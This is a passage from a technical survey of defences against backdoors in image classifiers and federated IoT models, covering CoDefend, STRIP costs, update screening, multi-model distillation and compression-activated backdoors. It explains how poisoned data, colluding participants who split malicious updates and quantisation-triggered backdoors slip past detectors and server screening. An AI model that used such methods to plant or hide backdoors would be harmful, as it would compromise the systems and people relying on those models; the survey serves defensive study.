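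CoDefend takes a single flagged image as a sign that the model has a backdoor. If the device flags nothing, the owner uses the model without contacting the server. At a false alarm rate of 0.38%, one of the rates in the experiments, the device would flag at least one of 1,000 clean images 98% of the time, even if the model had no backdoor. Requiring ten flags would cut this to about 0.6%. A lack of flags doesn't show that the model is safe either, because the batch may contain no triggered images, so the device has to keep testing while the model is in use.

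### Detection and repair in the experiments

Liu and colleagues planted all-to-one backdoors in networks for handwritten digits, traffic signs, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs with 100 classes. They poisoned between 0.2% and 1% of the training images. They tested the detector on 500 clean and 500 triggered images, with 100 blends per image.

In their paper, the "false negative rate" is the share of clean images that the detector flags, and the "false positive rate" is the share of triggered images that it lets through, the reverse of common usage. The table calls these false alarms and misses instead. Every backdoor had an attack success rate (ASR) of 100% before the repair.

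| Images and trigger | False alarms | Misses | CA before | CA after | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, trigger A | 0.1% | 0% | 98.70% | 98.62% | 1.97% |
| Traffic signs, trigger B | 0.6% | 0% | 95.80% | 95.26% | 2.06% |
| CIFAR-10, trigger C | 0.38% | 0% | 88.27% | 87.18% | 2.53% |
| CIFAR-10, trigger D | 0.46% | 0% | 88.19% | 87.21% | 1.66% |
| CIFAR-100, trigger C | 1.2% | 0.8% | 70.46% | 69.35% | 2.19% |
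| CIFAR-100, trigger D | 1.6% | 1.2% | 68.37% | 68.05% | 3.47% |

The false alarm rates of 0.1%, 0.38% and 0.46% cannot come from a single run on 500 clean images, because each false alarm adds 0.2 percentage points. The researchers may have averaged several runs, but they don't explain the figures. They also say the threshold was predefined but not how they chose it. If they chose it after seeing the entropies of the triggered images, the error rates would be lower than a real defender could expect.

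For comparison, Liu and colleagues report results for SentiNet, an older detector that looks for the image region that most influences the label. On CIFAR-10 with trigger C, SentiNet had a false alarm rate of 5.74% and a miss rate of 6.04%.

The repair lowered clean accuracy (CA) by between 0.08 and 1.11 points. The small loss on CIFAR-100 is surprising, because 500 clean images amount to only five per class. When NNoculation had about two images of each person, its face network lost up to 12 points. The tasks and procedures differ too much to say why CoDefend did better.

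The experiments do not show how much of the repair is due to CycleGAN. Liu and colleagues retrained each network for 100 passes through the clean and generated images, but report no test with the clean images alone. Ordinary retraining removes some backdoors completely and barely affects others, so the clean images alone could account for all of the repair or very little of it.

The researchers also trained one CIFAR-10 network with two random triggers for the same label. STRIP separated clean and triggered images almost perfectly, and the repair reduced the ASR from 100% to below 5%. They do not report the CA after that repair.

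The comparison with other defences slightly overstates CoDefend's CA. It lists the CA from before the repair, 88.27%, alongside the ASR of 2.53%. The correct CA is 87.18%, which is lower than those listed for Neural Cleanse (89.18%), NNoculation (87.52%) and GangSweep (87.4%), another defence that reconstructs triggers with generated images. CoDefend still has the lowest ASR in the comparison, against 3.9% for GangSweep, the next lowest, and 9.31% for NNoculation.

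### What STRIP costs on a thin device

Liu and colleagues argue that thin devices can run the detector because it needs only light operations, such as blending images and calculating entropy. They leave out classifying the blends, which takes the most computation. The detector took up to 90 seconds for 1,000 inputs, which required 100,000 network runs at about 0.9 milliseconds each. This test used a PC with a 3.2 GHz Intel Core i5 processor and 8 GB of memory, which is much faster than a thin device.

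Published speed tests allow a rough estimate. *MLPerf Tiny Benchmark* (2021) defines standard tasks for microcontrollers, the small low-power chips that control many IoT devices. One task is CIFAR-10 classification with a 96 KB network. The chip maker STMicroelectronics has measured this network on its own chips, but the benchmark's organisers have not verified the results. The slowest chip listed in its *STM32Cube.AI model performances* takes 179 milliseconds per run. Official results quoted by Plumerai (2022), which sells software for running such networks, range from 173 to 390 milliseconds for the same chip with different software.

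Some newer microcontrollers include an accelerator for neural networks. In *Benchmarking Energy and Latency in TinyML*, Bartoli, Veronesi and colleagues (2025) found that one of these took 1.8 milliseconds per image with a similar small network. Running the network took only 0.23 milliseconds of this, and loading the image into memory took most of the rest. STRIP would also have to do this loading in some form for each blend.

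*Real-Time Performance Benchmarking of TinyML Models in Embedded Systems* (2025) reports that MobileNet V2, a larger image network, takes 514 milliseconds on a Raspberry Pi 4, a credit-card-sized computer. The next table multiplies these times by 100, the number of blends. All the STRIP figures are estimates except the PC's 90 seconds, which was measured.

| Device | Network | One run | STRIP on one input | STRIP on 1,000 inputs | Energy for STRIP on one input |
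|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microcontroller, 120 MHz | Small | 179 ms | 18 s | 5 hours | 0.75 J |
| Low-power microcontroller, 160 MHz | Small | 116 ms | 12 s | 3.2 hours | 0.29 J |
| Fast microcontroller, 550 MHz | Small | 21.7 ms | 2.2 s | 36 minutes | 0.69 J |
| Microcontroller with accelerator | Small | 1.8 ms | 0.18 s | 3 minutes | 0.03 J |
| Raspberry Pi 4 | MobileNet V2 | 514 ms | 51 s | 14 hours | No figure |
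| PC used for CoDefend | CoDefend's test network | 0.9 ms | 0.09 s | 90 s | No figure |

On a microcontroller without an accelerator, STRIP would take 2 to 18 seconds per image, which is too slow for the device to check each frame before acting on it. STRIP would also drain the battery faster. If the 120 MHz chip classified one image a minute, a battery with 10,000 joules available for classification would last about two and a half years without STRIP and nine days with it. Powering the camera and radio from the same battery would shorten both times.

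Memory is less of a problem for small images. The 120 MHz chip has 2 MB of permanent storage, and the network takes up 129 KB of it. The 100 images for blending need about 300 KB, and all 500 clean images need 1.5 MB. At 224 by 224 pixels, though, 100 uncompressed images would take up 15 MB.

In 2020, Javaheripi and colleagues called the repeated network runs required by STRIP and similar tests "prohibitive for embedded applications". They were presenting a competing method, but the estimates support their claim for microcontrollers without an accelerator.

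A device can reduce the load by testing only some inputs. If the 120 MHz chip classifies one image a second, it has time left to test about one in 22. The device could still collect samples for the server, but the tests would no longer protect it in the meantime, since most triggered images would go unchecked.

It could also use fewer blends. Ten were enough for one of the original traffic-sign tests, which would reduce the estimate for the 120 MHz chip to 1.8 seconds. But *When the World Lies* (2026), a study of backdoors in models that help control machines, found that eight blends per control step made STRIP impractical for real-time control.

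Another option is to replace STRIP with a test that needs fewer runs. The test by Xue and colleagues classifies each input twice, which would take about 0.36 seconds on the 120 MHz chip. It would suit a divided system because the server could compute the perturbation once, using white-box access, and send it to the device. But the test flagged about 10% of clean CIFAR-10 images, so the server would receive many more clean images than with STRIP.

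Liu and colleagues contrast their 90 seconds with the more than ten minutes that NNoculation needs to train its partly repaired copy. NNoculation trains this copy once and then adds one network run per input, while STRIP adds 100. If both ran on CoDefend's PC, STRIP's extra runs would cancel out the ten minutes it had saved after about 6,700 inputs. A camera that classifies one image a second would reach that number in under two hours.

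Neither figure includes training CycleGAN, which took about five hours on a desktop graphics card in the NNoculation experiments. Liu and colleagues trained theirs for 200 passes through the data but don't report how long that took. They describe CoDefend's computing requirements as "low" and its execution time as "short", but these descriptions apply at most to the device's share of the work.

### How many of the flagged images carry the trigger

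In CoDefend's experiments, half of the test images contained a trigger. On CIFAR-10 with trigger C, the device would have flagged all 500 triggered images and about two clean ones, so almost all of the server's examples contained the trigger. An attacker is unlikely to add a trigger to half of a real device's inputs.

The next table shows what the same detector would flag among 100,000 inputs, with a false alarm rate of 0.38% and no misses.

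| Triggered share of inputs | Triggered images flagged | Clean images flagged | Triggered share of flagged images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50,000 | 190 | 99.6% |
| 4% | 4,000 | 365 | 92% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 380 | 21% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 380 | 2.6% |

If 0.1% of inputs are triggered, about 380 of the 480 flagged images are clean, even though the detector flags every triggered image and only a very small fraction of clean ones. CycleGAN would then learn mainly from clean images that happen to have low entropy. Liu and colleagues did not test the repair with such a mixture.

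Where STRIP works, CoDefend should still quarantine a purer set of images than NNoculation. In one test, NNoculation's final ASR came close to zero only when more than about 4% of inputs were triggered. At that rate, at most 42% of its quarantined images would have carried the trigger, compared with 92% for CoDefend. CoDefend would reach 42% with only about 0.27% of inputs triggered. If CycleGAN's performance depends mainly on purity, CoDefend might therefore work against an attacker who uses the trigger about 15 times less often, but no experiment has tested this.

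Collecting the images also takes longer when fewer inputs contain the trigger. If 4% of inputs contain it, the device would have to test about 11,500 images to flag 500, which would take the 120 MHz chip about two and a half days of continuous work. If 0.1% contain it, the device would have to test about 104,000 images, which would take three weeks.

An owner who measures the false alarm rate on 500 clean images could use a rise in the flag rate to detect an attack only if triggered images were much more common than 0.1%. When 0.1% of images carry the trigger, the flag rate rises from 0.38% to 0.48%. The owner could not recognise this increase, because 500 images give the false alarm rate only to within roughly 0.3 percentage points.

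### Triggers that never reach the server

The server can learn only from the images it receives, so CoDefend misses the triggers that STRIP misses. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it has limited success against source-specific triggers and leave this to future work. They designed it only for backdoors that come from poisoned training data, not for attacks that insert extra neurons or flip bits in memory.

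A trigger that works on every class can also get past the device's detector, as the Post-it note did in the retests of STRIP. If a fifth of the traffic signs carried the note and the false alarm rate were 5%, only about a third of the flagged images would contain it, compared with up to 89% of NNoculation's quarantine set.

A limited search found no independent test of CoDefend as a whole. *When the World Lies*, a newer paper, tests its detection stage, STRIP, on a different kind of model. STRIP separated clean and triggered observations perfectly when the trigger was a patch (AUC 1.00), but the AUC fell to 0.72 when the trigger was a pattern added to the pixel values. According to the paper, blending washed out the pattern before it could affect the chosen action. This is further evidence that blending also caused STRIP's earlier failures.

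The same study proposes a variant that uses the model's internal representation of the observation rather than the chosen action. Its AUC was 1.00 for both triggers, and it needed a fraction of the computation on the patch trigger. It requires access to the model's internal values, which a CoDefend device could have if its owner holds the model file. It has not been tested on an image classifier.

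Liu and colleagues report no experiment with an adaptive attacker. If an attacker manipulated the entropies to evade STRIP, nothing would trigger the device to contact the server, although the owner might still notice abnormal entropies on clean images.

CoDefend is intended for industrial use, but its experiments used digits, traffic signs and everyday photographs. The researchers did not test it on vibration, temperature or other factory readings, and they leave text and speech to future work.

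### What the device reveals to the server

The repair in the experiments used 500 flagged and 500 clean images. Uncompressed, these take up about 3 MB at 32 by 32 pixels, which most network connections can carry easily, and about 150 MB at 224 by 224 pixels. The server also needs the labels of the clean images and the model itself. The microcontroller networks in the speed tests store their parameters as 8-bit numbers to save space. Retraining usually starts from a more precise version, so the owner may have to supply the original file.

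CoDefend sends fewer images than a system that uploads every input for the server to check. But when attacks are rare, most of the images that leave the device have nothing to do with an attack. In the example with 0.1% of inputs triggered, 380 of the 480 uploaded images would be ordinary camera pictures.

The clean validation set can be just as sensitive. Liu and colleagues illustrate their system with a network that recognises fetal ultrasound images. Its validation set would consist of patients' scans, and each false alarm would send another scan to the server. The researchers note that privacy often prevents a vendor from sharing training data, but they describe no privacy measure for the images that CoDefend transfers.

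An owner could reduce the exposure by encrypting the images on their way to the server, though this would not protect them from whoever runs it. If the server already has suitable labelled images, perhaps from a public collection, the device has to send only the flagged images. If the trigger is visible, the owner could also have the flagged images sorted by hand and send only those that contain it, though whoever sorts them would see every flagged image.

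Some methods avoid the transfer. Javaheripi and colleagues, for example, clean each input on the device. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (2026) proposes checking a model using its structure and the parameters of its last layer, without images or a graphics card. The owner could use such a check to decide whether to send images to a server, but it does not supply CycleGAN with examples of the trigger.

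### Trusting the repaired model

CoDefend assumes that the edge server is honest. The server receives white-box access to the model, retrains it and returns it, so a malicious or hacked server could replace the old backdoor with a new one. The owner would then again have a backdoored network that someone else trained.

Before using the returned model, the device can run the clean validation set through it to check whether its accuracy has fallen. It can also run some flagged images, preferably ones it did not send to the server, to check whether the old trigger still works. These two tests need little computation, but neither can detect a new trigger. The device would also have to set a new STRIP threshold, because the entropies depend on the model. With 500 clean images and 100 blends for each, this would take the 120 MHz chip about two and a half hours.

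*Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (2025) addresses dishonest servers with a method for clients that have too little computing power to train or inspect a model. The client has several cloud providers carry out the same training and checks their results for deviations from the agreed data and procedure. In a test where half of the providers were malicious and each of these planted a different backdoor, the method identified 99.6% of them. A malicious server could easily bypass existing defences in this setting by lowering the learning rate while it trained on the triggered data.

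An owner could have several edge servers repair the same model in this way. The servers would all need to use the same training data and settings, including those for CycleGAN. The owner would pay for each repair several times, and every server would receive the private images, so the extra protection against a dishonest server would reduce privacy. The study also mentions defences that force a server to follow the agreed procedure, either inside a secure enclave (a protected area of its processor) or through cryptographic proofs that it did the computation correctly.

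The owner could also retrain the network without the server. *Empowering On-Device Model Adaptation with an Edge AI Inference Accelerator* (2026) trained ResNet-18, the design that CoDefend used for CIFAR-100, on a Raspberry Pi 5 with an added accelerator chip. Training took 6.04 milliseconds per image, compared with 13.70 on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small board with a graphics processor. It also used less than a third of the Jetson's energy. CoDefend's retraining, which consists of 100 passes through 1,000 images, would take an estimated ten minutes or so at the same speed, assuming similar image sizes. Networks of other designs gained less from the accelerator.

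A factory or home could use a Raspberry Pi, which is far more powerful than a microcontroller, as a gateway for many thin devices. The server would then only have to train CycleGAN and send back the generated images, and the gateway would retrain the model itself. This would make it harder for a dishonest server to plant a backdoor, because the gateway would assign the labels from its own records. The server could still plant one by returning images of the wrong objects, so that the labels no longer fit. For visible objects, the owner could check for this by comparing a sample of the generated images with the clean ones they came from.

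*Edge-Cloud Collaborative Defense against Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, by Yang, Zheng and colleagues, divides a defence between the edge and the cloud. The defence is designed for networks that many devices train together, where a backdoor from one edge node can spread quickly to the others.

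## Defences that pool many devices or many models

Federated learning trains one network on data from many devices without collecting the data in one place. In every round, a server sends the current network to some of the devices. Each device trains it on its own data and returns the new parameters, and the server combines them. The usual rule, federated averaging, gives more weight to devices with more data:

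$$G^{t} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{n_i}{N}\, W_i^{t}$$

$W_i^t$ stands for the parameters from device $i$ in round $t$, $n_i$ for the device's number of training examples, and $N$ for the total number of examples across all $n$ devices.

Every device receives the average, so one participant can pass a backdoor to all the others. *Stability-Based Analysis and Defense against Backdoor Attacks on Edge Computing Services* (2021) reports this spread in simulations, starting from one or more edge nodes. Averaging across ten devices with equal amounts of data reduces a malicious change to a tenth of its original effect, but a participant can cancel this reduction by multiplying its change by ten before sending it. Many defences therefore look for unusually large updates.

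### Poisoned data from honest participants

An attacker may not need to control any participant. Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2020) attacked a system called DÏoT in *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning-based IoT Intrusion Detection System*. DÏoT protects homes through their Wi-Fi routers, called security gateways. Each gateway learns the normal packet sequences of each type of device and raises an alarm when traffic doesn't fit. The gateways train together because a single smart plug or weather sensor produces too little traffic to learn from quickly.

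In the attack, compromised household devices mix some malware traffic into their normal traffic. The gateways train on the mixture as if it were all normal, so the shared model learns to accept the malware traffic, which itself acts as the trigger.

The researchers used recordings from 46 devices and traffic from the Mirai malware. In a test with 100 gateways, 20 had a compromised device, and the malware traffic at those gateways amounted to 35% of the normal traffic. The shared model then accepted all of the malware traffic. It rejected some malware traffic only when 5% or fewer of the gateways had a compromised device.

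A rate of 35% is close to DÏoT's detection threshold. Across five device types, DÏoT flagged a window of traffic once the malicious share reached 36.7% on average, with a spread of 6.5 points. If that spread is a standard deviation and the thresholds are normally distributed, DÏoT would flag about 40% of windows with a malicious share of 35%. The gateways would leave those windows out of training, and the alarms might alert the owner.

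Nguyen and colleagues report that their attack also gets past defences that compare the gateways' models. These defences are designed to detect dishonest gateways, but all the gateways in this attack are honest. According to *ProtegoFed* (2026), which deals with poisoned data scattered among clients, existing federated defences address only deliberately malicious clients.

### Screening the updates

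Most of these defences run on the server, before it averages the updates. Multi-Krum keeps the updates that lie closest to the others. FoolsGold gives less weight to devices whose updates are too similar, since they may be working together. FLTrust computes its own update from a small clean dataset and gives more weight to devices whose updates resemble it. Nguyen (2024) presents FLAME, along with DÏoT, in *IoT Security*. FLAME groups the updates to find outliers, shrinks large updates and adds noise to weaken any remaining backdoor.

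*MITDBA* (Wang, Zhai and colleagues, 2024) addresses malicious devices that do not all use the same trigger. It summarises the devices' models with Gram matrices, which contain the products of pairs of features. These products can differ between models even when the features' averages are the same. Suppose that, on two inputs, a pair of features has the values (1, 1) and (−1, −1) in one model, and (1, −1) and (−1, 1) in another. Each feature averages zero in both models, but the product averages 1 in the first and −1 in the second.

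MITDBA then uses spectral signatures to find malicious devices. In its general form, this technique finds the direction $v$ in which the summaries $r_i$ vary most, and scores each device by its distance from the mean in that direction:

$$s_i = \left((r_i - \bar r)\cdot v\right)^2$$

Suppose nine honest devices have the value 1 in this direction and a malicious one has the value 6. The mean is 1.5, so the honest devices score 0.25 and the malicious one scores 20.25. With four malicious devices out of ten, the mean rises to 3 and the scores are 4 and 9. With five, every device scores 6.25, so the test can't separate them.

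After removing the suspicious devices, MITDBA limits the size of the remaining models' contributions. Wang and colleagues tested it on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and traffic signs. They report in their abstract that it mitigates attacks that get past earlier defences, but they give no attack success rate (ASR) or clean accuracy (CA) there.

### When participants collude

An attacker who finds a flaw in one model of camera may gain control of many participants at once. In *SoK*, Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026) measured the effect of adding attacker-controlled devices in simulations with 100 devices, ten of which took part in each round. Increasing the number of attacker-controlled devices from one to four or 14 raised the attack success rate in every configuration, by 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points on average.

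They also tested defences against four attackers, who either all trained on the whole trigger or each trained on one piece of it. The table shows the CIFAR-10 results, averaged over five runs. CA and the share of accepted updates are for the whole-trigger attack.

| Defence | CA | ASR, whole trigger | ASR, split trigger | Malicious updates accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 84.5% | 9.4% | 3.0% | 5.2% |
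| FLAME | 81.5% | 27.7% | 8.8% | 21.8% |
| FLTrust | 86.5% | 20.6% | 6.6% | 63.5% |
| Size limit and noise | 86.6% | 71.5% | 60.7% | 100% |

Screening worked fairly well here, and on two easier image datasets Multi-Krum, FLAME and FLTrust all kept the ASR below 3%. But these attackers did not disguise their updates.

Colluding participants can make each update look harmless while keeping the total the same. Lian and colleagues describe such an attack, which Alharbi, Guo and Yu designed for IoT systems in 2024. Suppose two malicious updates are (3, 4) and (3, −4). Each has length 5, and they add up to (6, 0). If both participants send (3, 0) instead, the sum is unchanged but each update has length 3. A server that screens updates by length may now accept both, and the average still contains the backdoor.

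FoolsGold might catch this example because the two updates are identical. *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (2026) builds on the same idea, that hiding one sign of an attack can make another more visible. Its defence, FedMAST, tracks several signs over many rounds, including whether a participant's updates become concentrated in a few directions.

Privacy measures can make this kind of screening impossible. Updates can reveal information about the data used to train them, so some systems use secure aggregation, which lets the server recover only their sum. The server therefore can't inspect individual updates or track one participant over time. It can still test the combined model, but Lian and colleagues note that such defences lower accuracy or need trusted resources, such as clean data.

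Screening can also exclude honest devices. A camera in a snowy region sends different updates from cameras elsewhere, so a server that removes outliers may discard information the shared model lacks. Nguyen describes DeepSight, an addition to FLAME that examines the models' internal structure to separate poisoned updates from those that reflect unusual data.

### Removing the backdoor at the edge and in the cloud

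Yang and colleagues try to remove the backdoor before an update leaves the edge node, and then screen the updates in the cloud. The edge stage relies on the observation that networks learn triggered examples faster than clean ones. It has three steps:

1. The edge node trains on its data while keeping the error on ordinary examples from falling below a set level. Triggered examples stand out because the network learns them so quickly.
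2. It separates these examples and trains the network to get them wrong, that is, to stop giving them the target label. Meanwhile it keeps training on the other examples as usual.
3. It restores the lost accuracy by self-distillation, in which the network learns from its own later layers.

The second step minimises the error $\ell$ on the presumed clean examples $\hat D_c$ and maximises it on the presumed triggered ones $\hat D_b$:

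$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in \hat D_c}\left[\ell(f_\theta(x), y)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in \hat D_b}\left[\ell(f_\theta(x), y)\right]$$

Here $y$ is the label in the training data, which for a triggered example is usually the attacker's. NNoculation needs the correct labels for unlearning, but this method doesn't. (Yang and colleagues write that the separated examples have large errors. This is probably a slip, since an example that the network has learned quickly has a small error.)

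For self-distillation, the node computes an attention map for each layer by adding up the strength of the layer's channels at each position in the image. It then trains each layer to produce a map like the next layer's, while also training the network on labels as usual.

The cloud server compares the direction of each update with that of the previous round's overall change and discards outliers. It then compares the remaining updates with each other and keeps the group that contains more than half of them. It averages the updates in that group and repeats the self-distillation with a small clean dataset.

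The experiments used CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18 network. Each cell gives the ASR and then the CA.

| Attack | No defence | Edge, after unlearning | Edge, after distillation | Edge and cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relabelled images | 99.3% / 74.4% | 6.3% / 58.9% | 6.3% / 80.2% | 5.0% / 80.0% |
| Triggered images with correct labels | 81.7% / 88.4% | 8.8% / 55.3% | 11.0% / 79.9% | 8.2% / 76.0% |
| Enlarged update kept close to honest ones | 99.6% / 81.9% | 2.7% / 50.3% | 5.4% / 81.3% | 3.4% / 80.3% |

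Unlearning alone lowers CA by up to 33 points, which would make the network useless. Distillation recovers most of the lost CA but also brings back a little of the backdoor in two of the three cases. The paper's text gives a CA above 90% and an ASR of 0.08%, but its tables do not support these figures.

A dishonest edge node can skip the edge stage, so testing the cloud stage alone is more relevant to that case. Yang and colleagues did this only against the enlarged update, where the cloud stage left an ASR of 3.5% and a CA of 81.7%. They also spread the images evenly at random among the nodes, which made honest updates easy to recognise as a group. They say that the server cannot access individual updates, but it has to compare them, which rules out ordinary secure aggregation.

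The design also puts a heavy load on the edge nodes. Yang and colleagues justify it by saying that limited bandwidth and unstable connections keep edge devices from retraining, but their defence adds two training stages. They acknowledge that it takes longer, and they ran all of it on a desktop graphics card.

A server could instead repair the shared model after training. Lian and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 with only 100 clean images. Fine-pruning and ordinary retraining left the backdoors in place. Neural Cleanse reduced the ASR to between 12% and 58%, but also lowered CA by 5.6 to 9.6 points. The remaining ASR was highest, at 58.4%, when each attacker had trained on a piece of the trigger in a different corner of the image. It was 35.4% when all attackers had used the whole trigger in the same corners.

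If the trigger was split into pieces, the owner should also test each known piece separately after a repair, because networks trained on pieces often responded to one piece almost as strongly as to the whole trigger. A single piece reached a median of 86% of the whole trigger's ASR. In these experiments, no piece still worked on its own after Neural Cleanse had removed the whole trigger, but none of the 15 earlier papers that Lian and colleagues examined included this test.

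### Filters that the server shares with devices

Devices can also share a detector. In *Mitigating the Backdoor Attack by Federated Filters for Industrial IoT Applications* (2021), the server builds several filters using explainable AI, techniques for finding which parts of an input led to a prediction, and sends them to the devices at random. When a filter flags an input, the device blurs the area with the trigger and changes the label so it can reuse the input instead of discarding it.

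At best, the filters recognised triggered inputs with 99% accuracy, and the victim's repaired model was 88% accurate on the suspicious inputs. The abstract gives no false alarm rate. Like BDMAE, the method seems unsuited to triggers that cover the whole image.

The random distribution is meant to stop an attacker from preparing for a particular filter. If there are five filters and a trigger evades only one, it would work on about a fifth of the devices. However, colluding participants could compare the filters they receive. Ten of them would have a 52% chance of holding all five, and could then look for a trigger that evades every one. The server could reduce this risk by making more filters, provided they don't all have the same weakness.

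### Combining models from several suppliers

An owner who doesn't train models can still pool models trained by others. If seven suppliers each deliver a network for the same task and only one network responds to a given trigger, the other six outvote it. The owner could also collect inputs on which the models disagree in a quarantine set, as NNoculation does with two versions of one model.

Heydari, Mansouri and Mahmoudi-Aznaveh (2025), in *Backdoor Defense via Aggregation of Outsourced Models using Multi-Stage Knowledge Distillation*, condense the seven models into one. They average the models' class scores and train an intermediate network to match the average on clean images. They then train a smaller "student" network to match the intermediate one. Both stages minimise

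$$\alpha\,T^2\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\mathrm{softmax}\left(\tfrac{g(x)}{T}\right)\Big\|\,\mathrm{softmax}\left(\tfrac{\bar z(x)}{T}\right)\right) + (1-\alpha)\,\ell\left(g(x),\,y\right)$$

where $g(x)$ contains the scores of the network in training, $\bar z(x)$ the scores to imitate, and $y$ the correct label. Softmax turns scores into probabilities, and KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. A higher temperature $T$ makes the probabilities more even, so the network also learns which wrong classes the teachers consider plausible. The weight $\alpha$ balances imitation against the correct labels.

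Each of the seven models in the experiments had a backdoor with the same target label but a different trigger. The table gives averages over the seven triggers for all results except those of the individual models.

| Model | CA, CIFAR-10 | ASR, CIFAR-10 | Triggered accuracy, CIFAR-10 | CA, digits | ASR, digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual models | 72.9% to 78.8% | 76.4% to 99.5% | 0.3% to 20.3% | 98.4% to 99.3% | 99.9% to 100% |
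| Soft vote | 83.9% | 12.0% | 69.6% | 99.5% | 17.2% |
| Majority vote | 83.1% | 5.1% | 76.9% | 99.5% | 5.6% |
| Intermediate network | 68.6% | 2.6% | 60.3% | 98.9% | 0.1% |
| Student | 66.8% | 5.4% | 58.2% | 98.9% | 0.1% |
| Clean network | 85.3% | 2.9% | 76.7% | 99.4% | 0% |

Distillation worked well on digits. On CIFAR-10, a plain majority vote was better in nearly every respect, with about the same ASR as the student and 16 points higher accuracy on clean images. The student was less accurate than any of the backdoored models it learned from. The 2.6% ASR in Heydari and colleagues' abstract is for the intermediate network, not the student that a device would run.

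The student's advantage is that it is smaller, with 2.8 million parameters compared with 57.4 million for the seven models together. But a vote may be practical with smaller networks. Seven copies of the 129 KB network from the microcontroller benchmark would take about 0.9 MB, and the 120 MHz chip would need about 1.3 seconds to run them all, far less than STRIP needs.

It is also unclear how much the seven models contribute to the student, which was trained on about 4,000 clean images for CIFAR-10 and 4,800 for digits. Heydari and colleagues do not compare it with a network trained from scratch on those images alone. Such a network would contain no planted backdoor, and on digits it would probably be quite accurate.

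Distillation on clean images probably removes these backdoors because it never uses the seven models' responses to a trigger. It doesn't remove every backdoor, though. In REFINE's experiments, the backdoor with the warping trigger passed almost intact to a model copied in a similar way. The seven-model experiments used only patches and blended pictures as triggers.

Voting depends on the models having different backdoors. Three of the seven CIFAR-10 triggers were about 75% similar, and the majority vote still worked. If four models responded to the same trigger, they would outvote the other three. This could happen if several suppliers started from the same downloaded network or bought the same poisoned dataset, so an owner should ask which network and data each model came from, not just who sold it. In federated learning, all participants receive the same network, so comparing the answers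 of two devices that both run it would reveal nothing.

### Inspecting a model that nobody may see

Owners of data and models may be unwilling to share them. *MP-BADNet+* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2022) therefore detects and mitigates backdoors using secure multi-party computation, which lets several computers calculate a result together without seeing each other's inputs.

A common way to do this is to split every number into random-looking shares. For example, an owner could split a parameter of 7 into 103, −58 and −38 and give one share to each of three computers. None of them can tell from its own share that the value is 7. The computers can add two secret numbers by each adding its own shares, but they have to exchange messages to multiply them, and a neural network needs a great many multiplications. The method therefore suits connected servers better than battery-powered sensors.

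Chen and colleagues prove their protocols secure by comparing them with an ideal case in which a trusted party does the calculation. The proof covers what the participants can learn from each other, not whether the detector finds a given backdoor. In their abstract, they call detection and mitigation effective but give no figures for either, or for the amount of communication.

Nguyen applies a similar idea to federated learning. A private version of FLAME screens the updates without revealing them to the server. It assumes that the server follows the procedure and at most tries to learn about the data.

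### Tests on real devices

A limited search found only one test from 2025 or 2026 that used real devices as participants. *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats* (2025) describes a system with 100 participants. Three Raspberry Pi 5 boards act as clients alongside a server with a desktop graphics card. Devices use remote attestation to prove to the server that their training software ran without interference. The experiments cover attacks that take over the software during training and alter the model update.

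Attestation could work with secure aggregation, because the server can check the software without seeing the update. But attestation can't verify that the training data is genuine. In the attack on DÏoT, the gateways would pass the check, since they run the correct software on poisoned traffic. Tests on a Raspberry Pi also provide little evidence about thin devices.

Communication would also burden the devices. The participants in this test trained for 30 rounds. A device that took part in every round with a network of 2.8 million parameters, at four bytes each, would send and receive about 670 MB in total. A 100 KB network would need only 6 MB, which many home connections could carry easily but a low-power radio might not.

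## Backdoors that appear after the model has been checked

An owner can inspect a model thoroughly, find nothing wrong and still end up with a backdoored device. The device usually runs a compressed version of the model, which can behave differently from the one the owner inspected. An attacker may also change the parameters in memory after installation, or build a backdoor that does nothing until the device has received many inputs containing the trigger.

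### How compression can activate a backdoor

Training normally uses 32-bit numbers. To fit a network onto a small device, engineers often quantise it, which means storing each parameter with fewer bits, typically eight. They may also prune it by setting the least important parameters to zero. Pandey and Ye (2025), in *Quantization Blindspots*, use a standard formula for rounding a parameter $\theta$ to $b$ bits, which comes down to

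$$Q(\theta) = s \cdot \mathrm{round}\left(\frac{\theta}{s}\right), \qquad s = \frac{\max|\theta|}{2^{b-1}-1}$$

The step $s$ depends on the largest parameter. If that is 0.7, the step with four bits is 0.7/7 = 0.1, and every parameter moves to the nearest multiple of 0.1. In this invented example, four features contribute to the target label's score, each through one parameter.

| Score | Before rounding | After rounding |
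|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Target label, triggered image | 4 × 0.16 = 0.64 | 4 × 0.2 = 0.80 |
| Target label, clean image | 0.16 + 0.16 + 0.14 + 0.14 = 0.60 | 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.60 |

The trigger works only after the network is rounded. On the clean image, the rounding errors cancel out. With eight bits, the errors would be about 18 times smaller, but a real network has enough parameters for small errors to add up. Pruning can also make a trigger work if it removes many small negative parameters that were suppressing it.

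*Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) reports a backdoor whose attack success rate (ASR) was negligible at 32-bit precision but rose sharply at 8-bit precision. An ordinary backdoor used for comparison worked almost every time at any precision. Pruning can also activate backdoors. Removing 10% of the parameters was enough in most network designs, but MobileNetV2 required 50%.

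These attacks depend on how the owner compresses the model, and a small change in the rounding method can stop them. *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (2025) presents an attack without this weakness. The attacker tampers with the quantisation process instead of the training, so the original model contains no backdoor for an inspection to find.

### Running the usual tests on a compressed model

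A backdoor activated by compression works like any other, so the owner could try to find it by testing the compressed model. Pandey and Ye examined how well such tests work on CIFAR-10 and traffic-sign networks containing an ordinary patch backdoor. Quantising the networks to 8 bits left the ASR above 99%. But Neural Cleanse, which looks for an unusually small trigger pattern, flagged both networks at 32 bits and neither at 8 bits.

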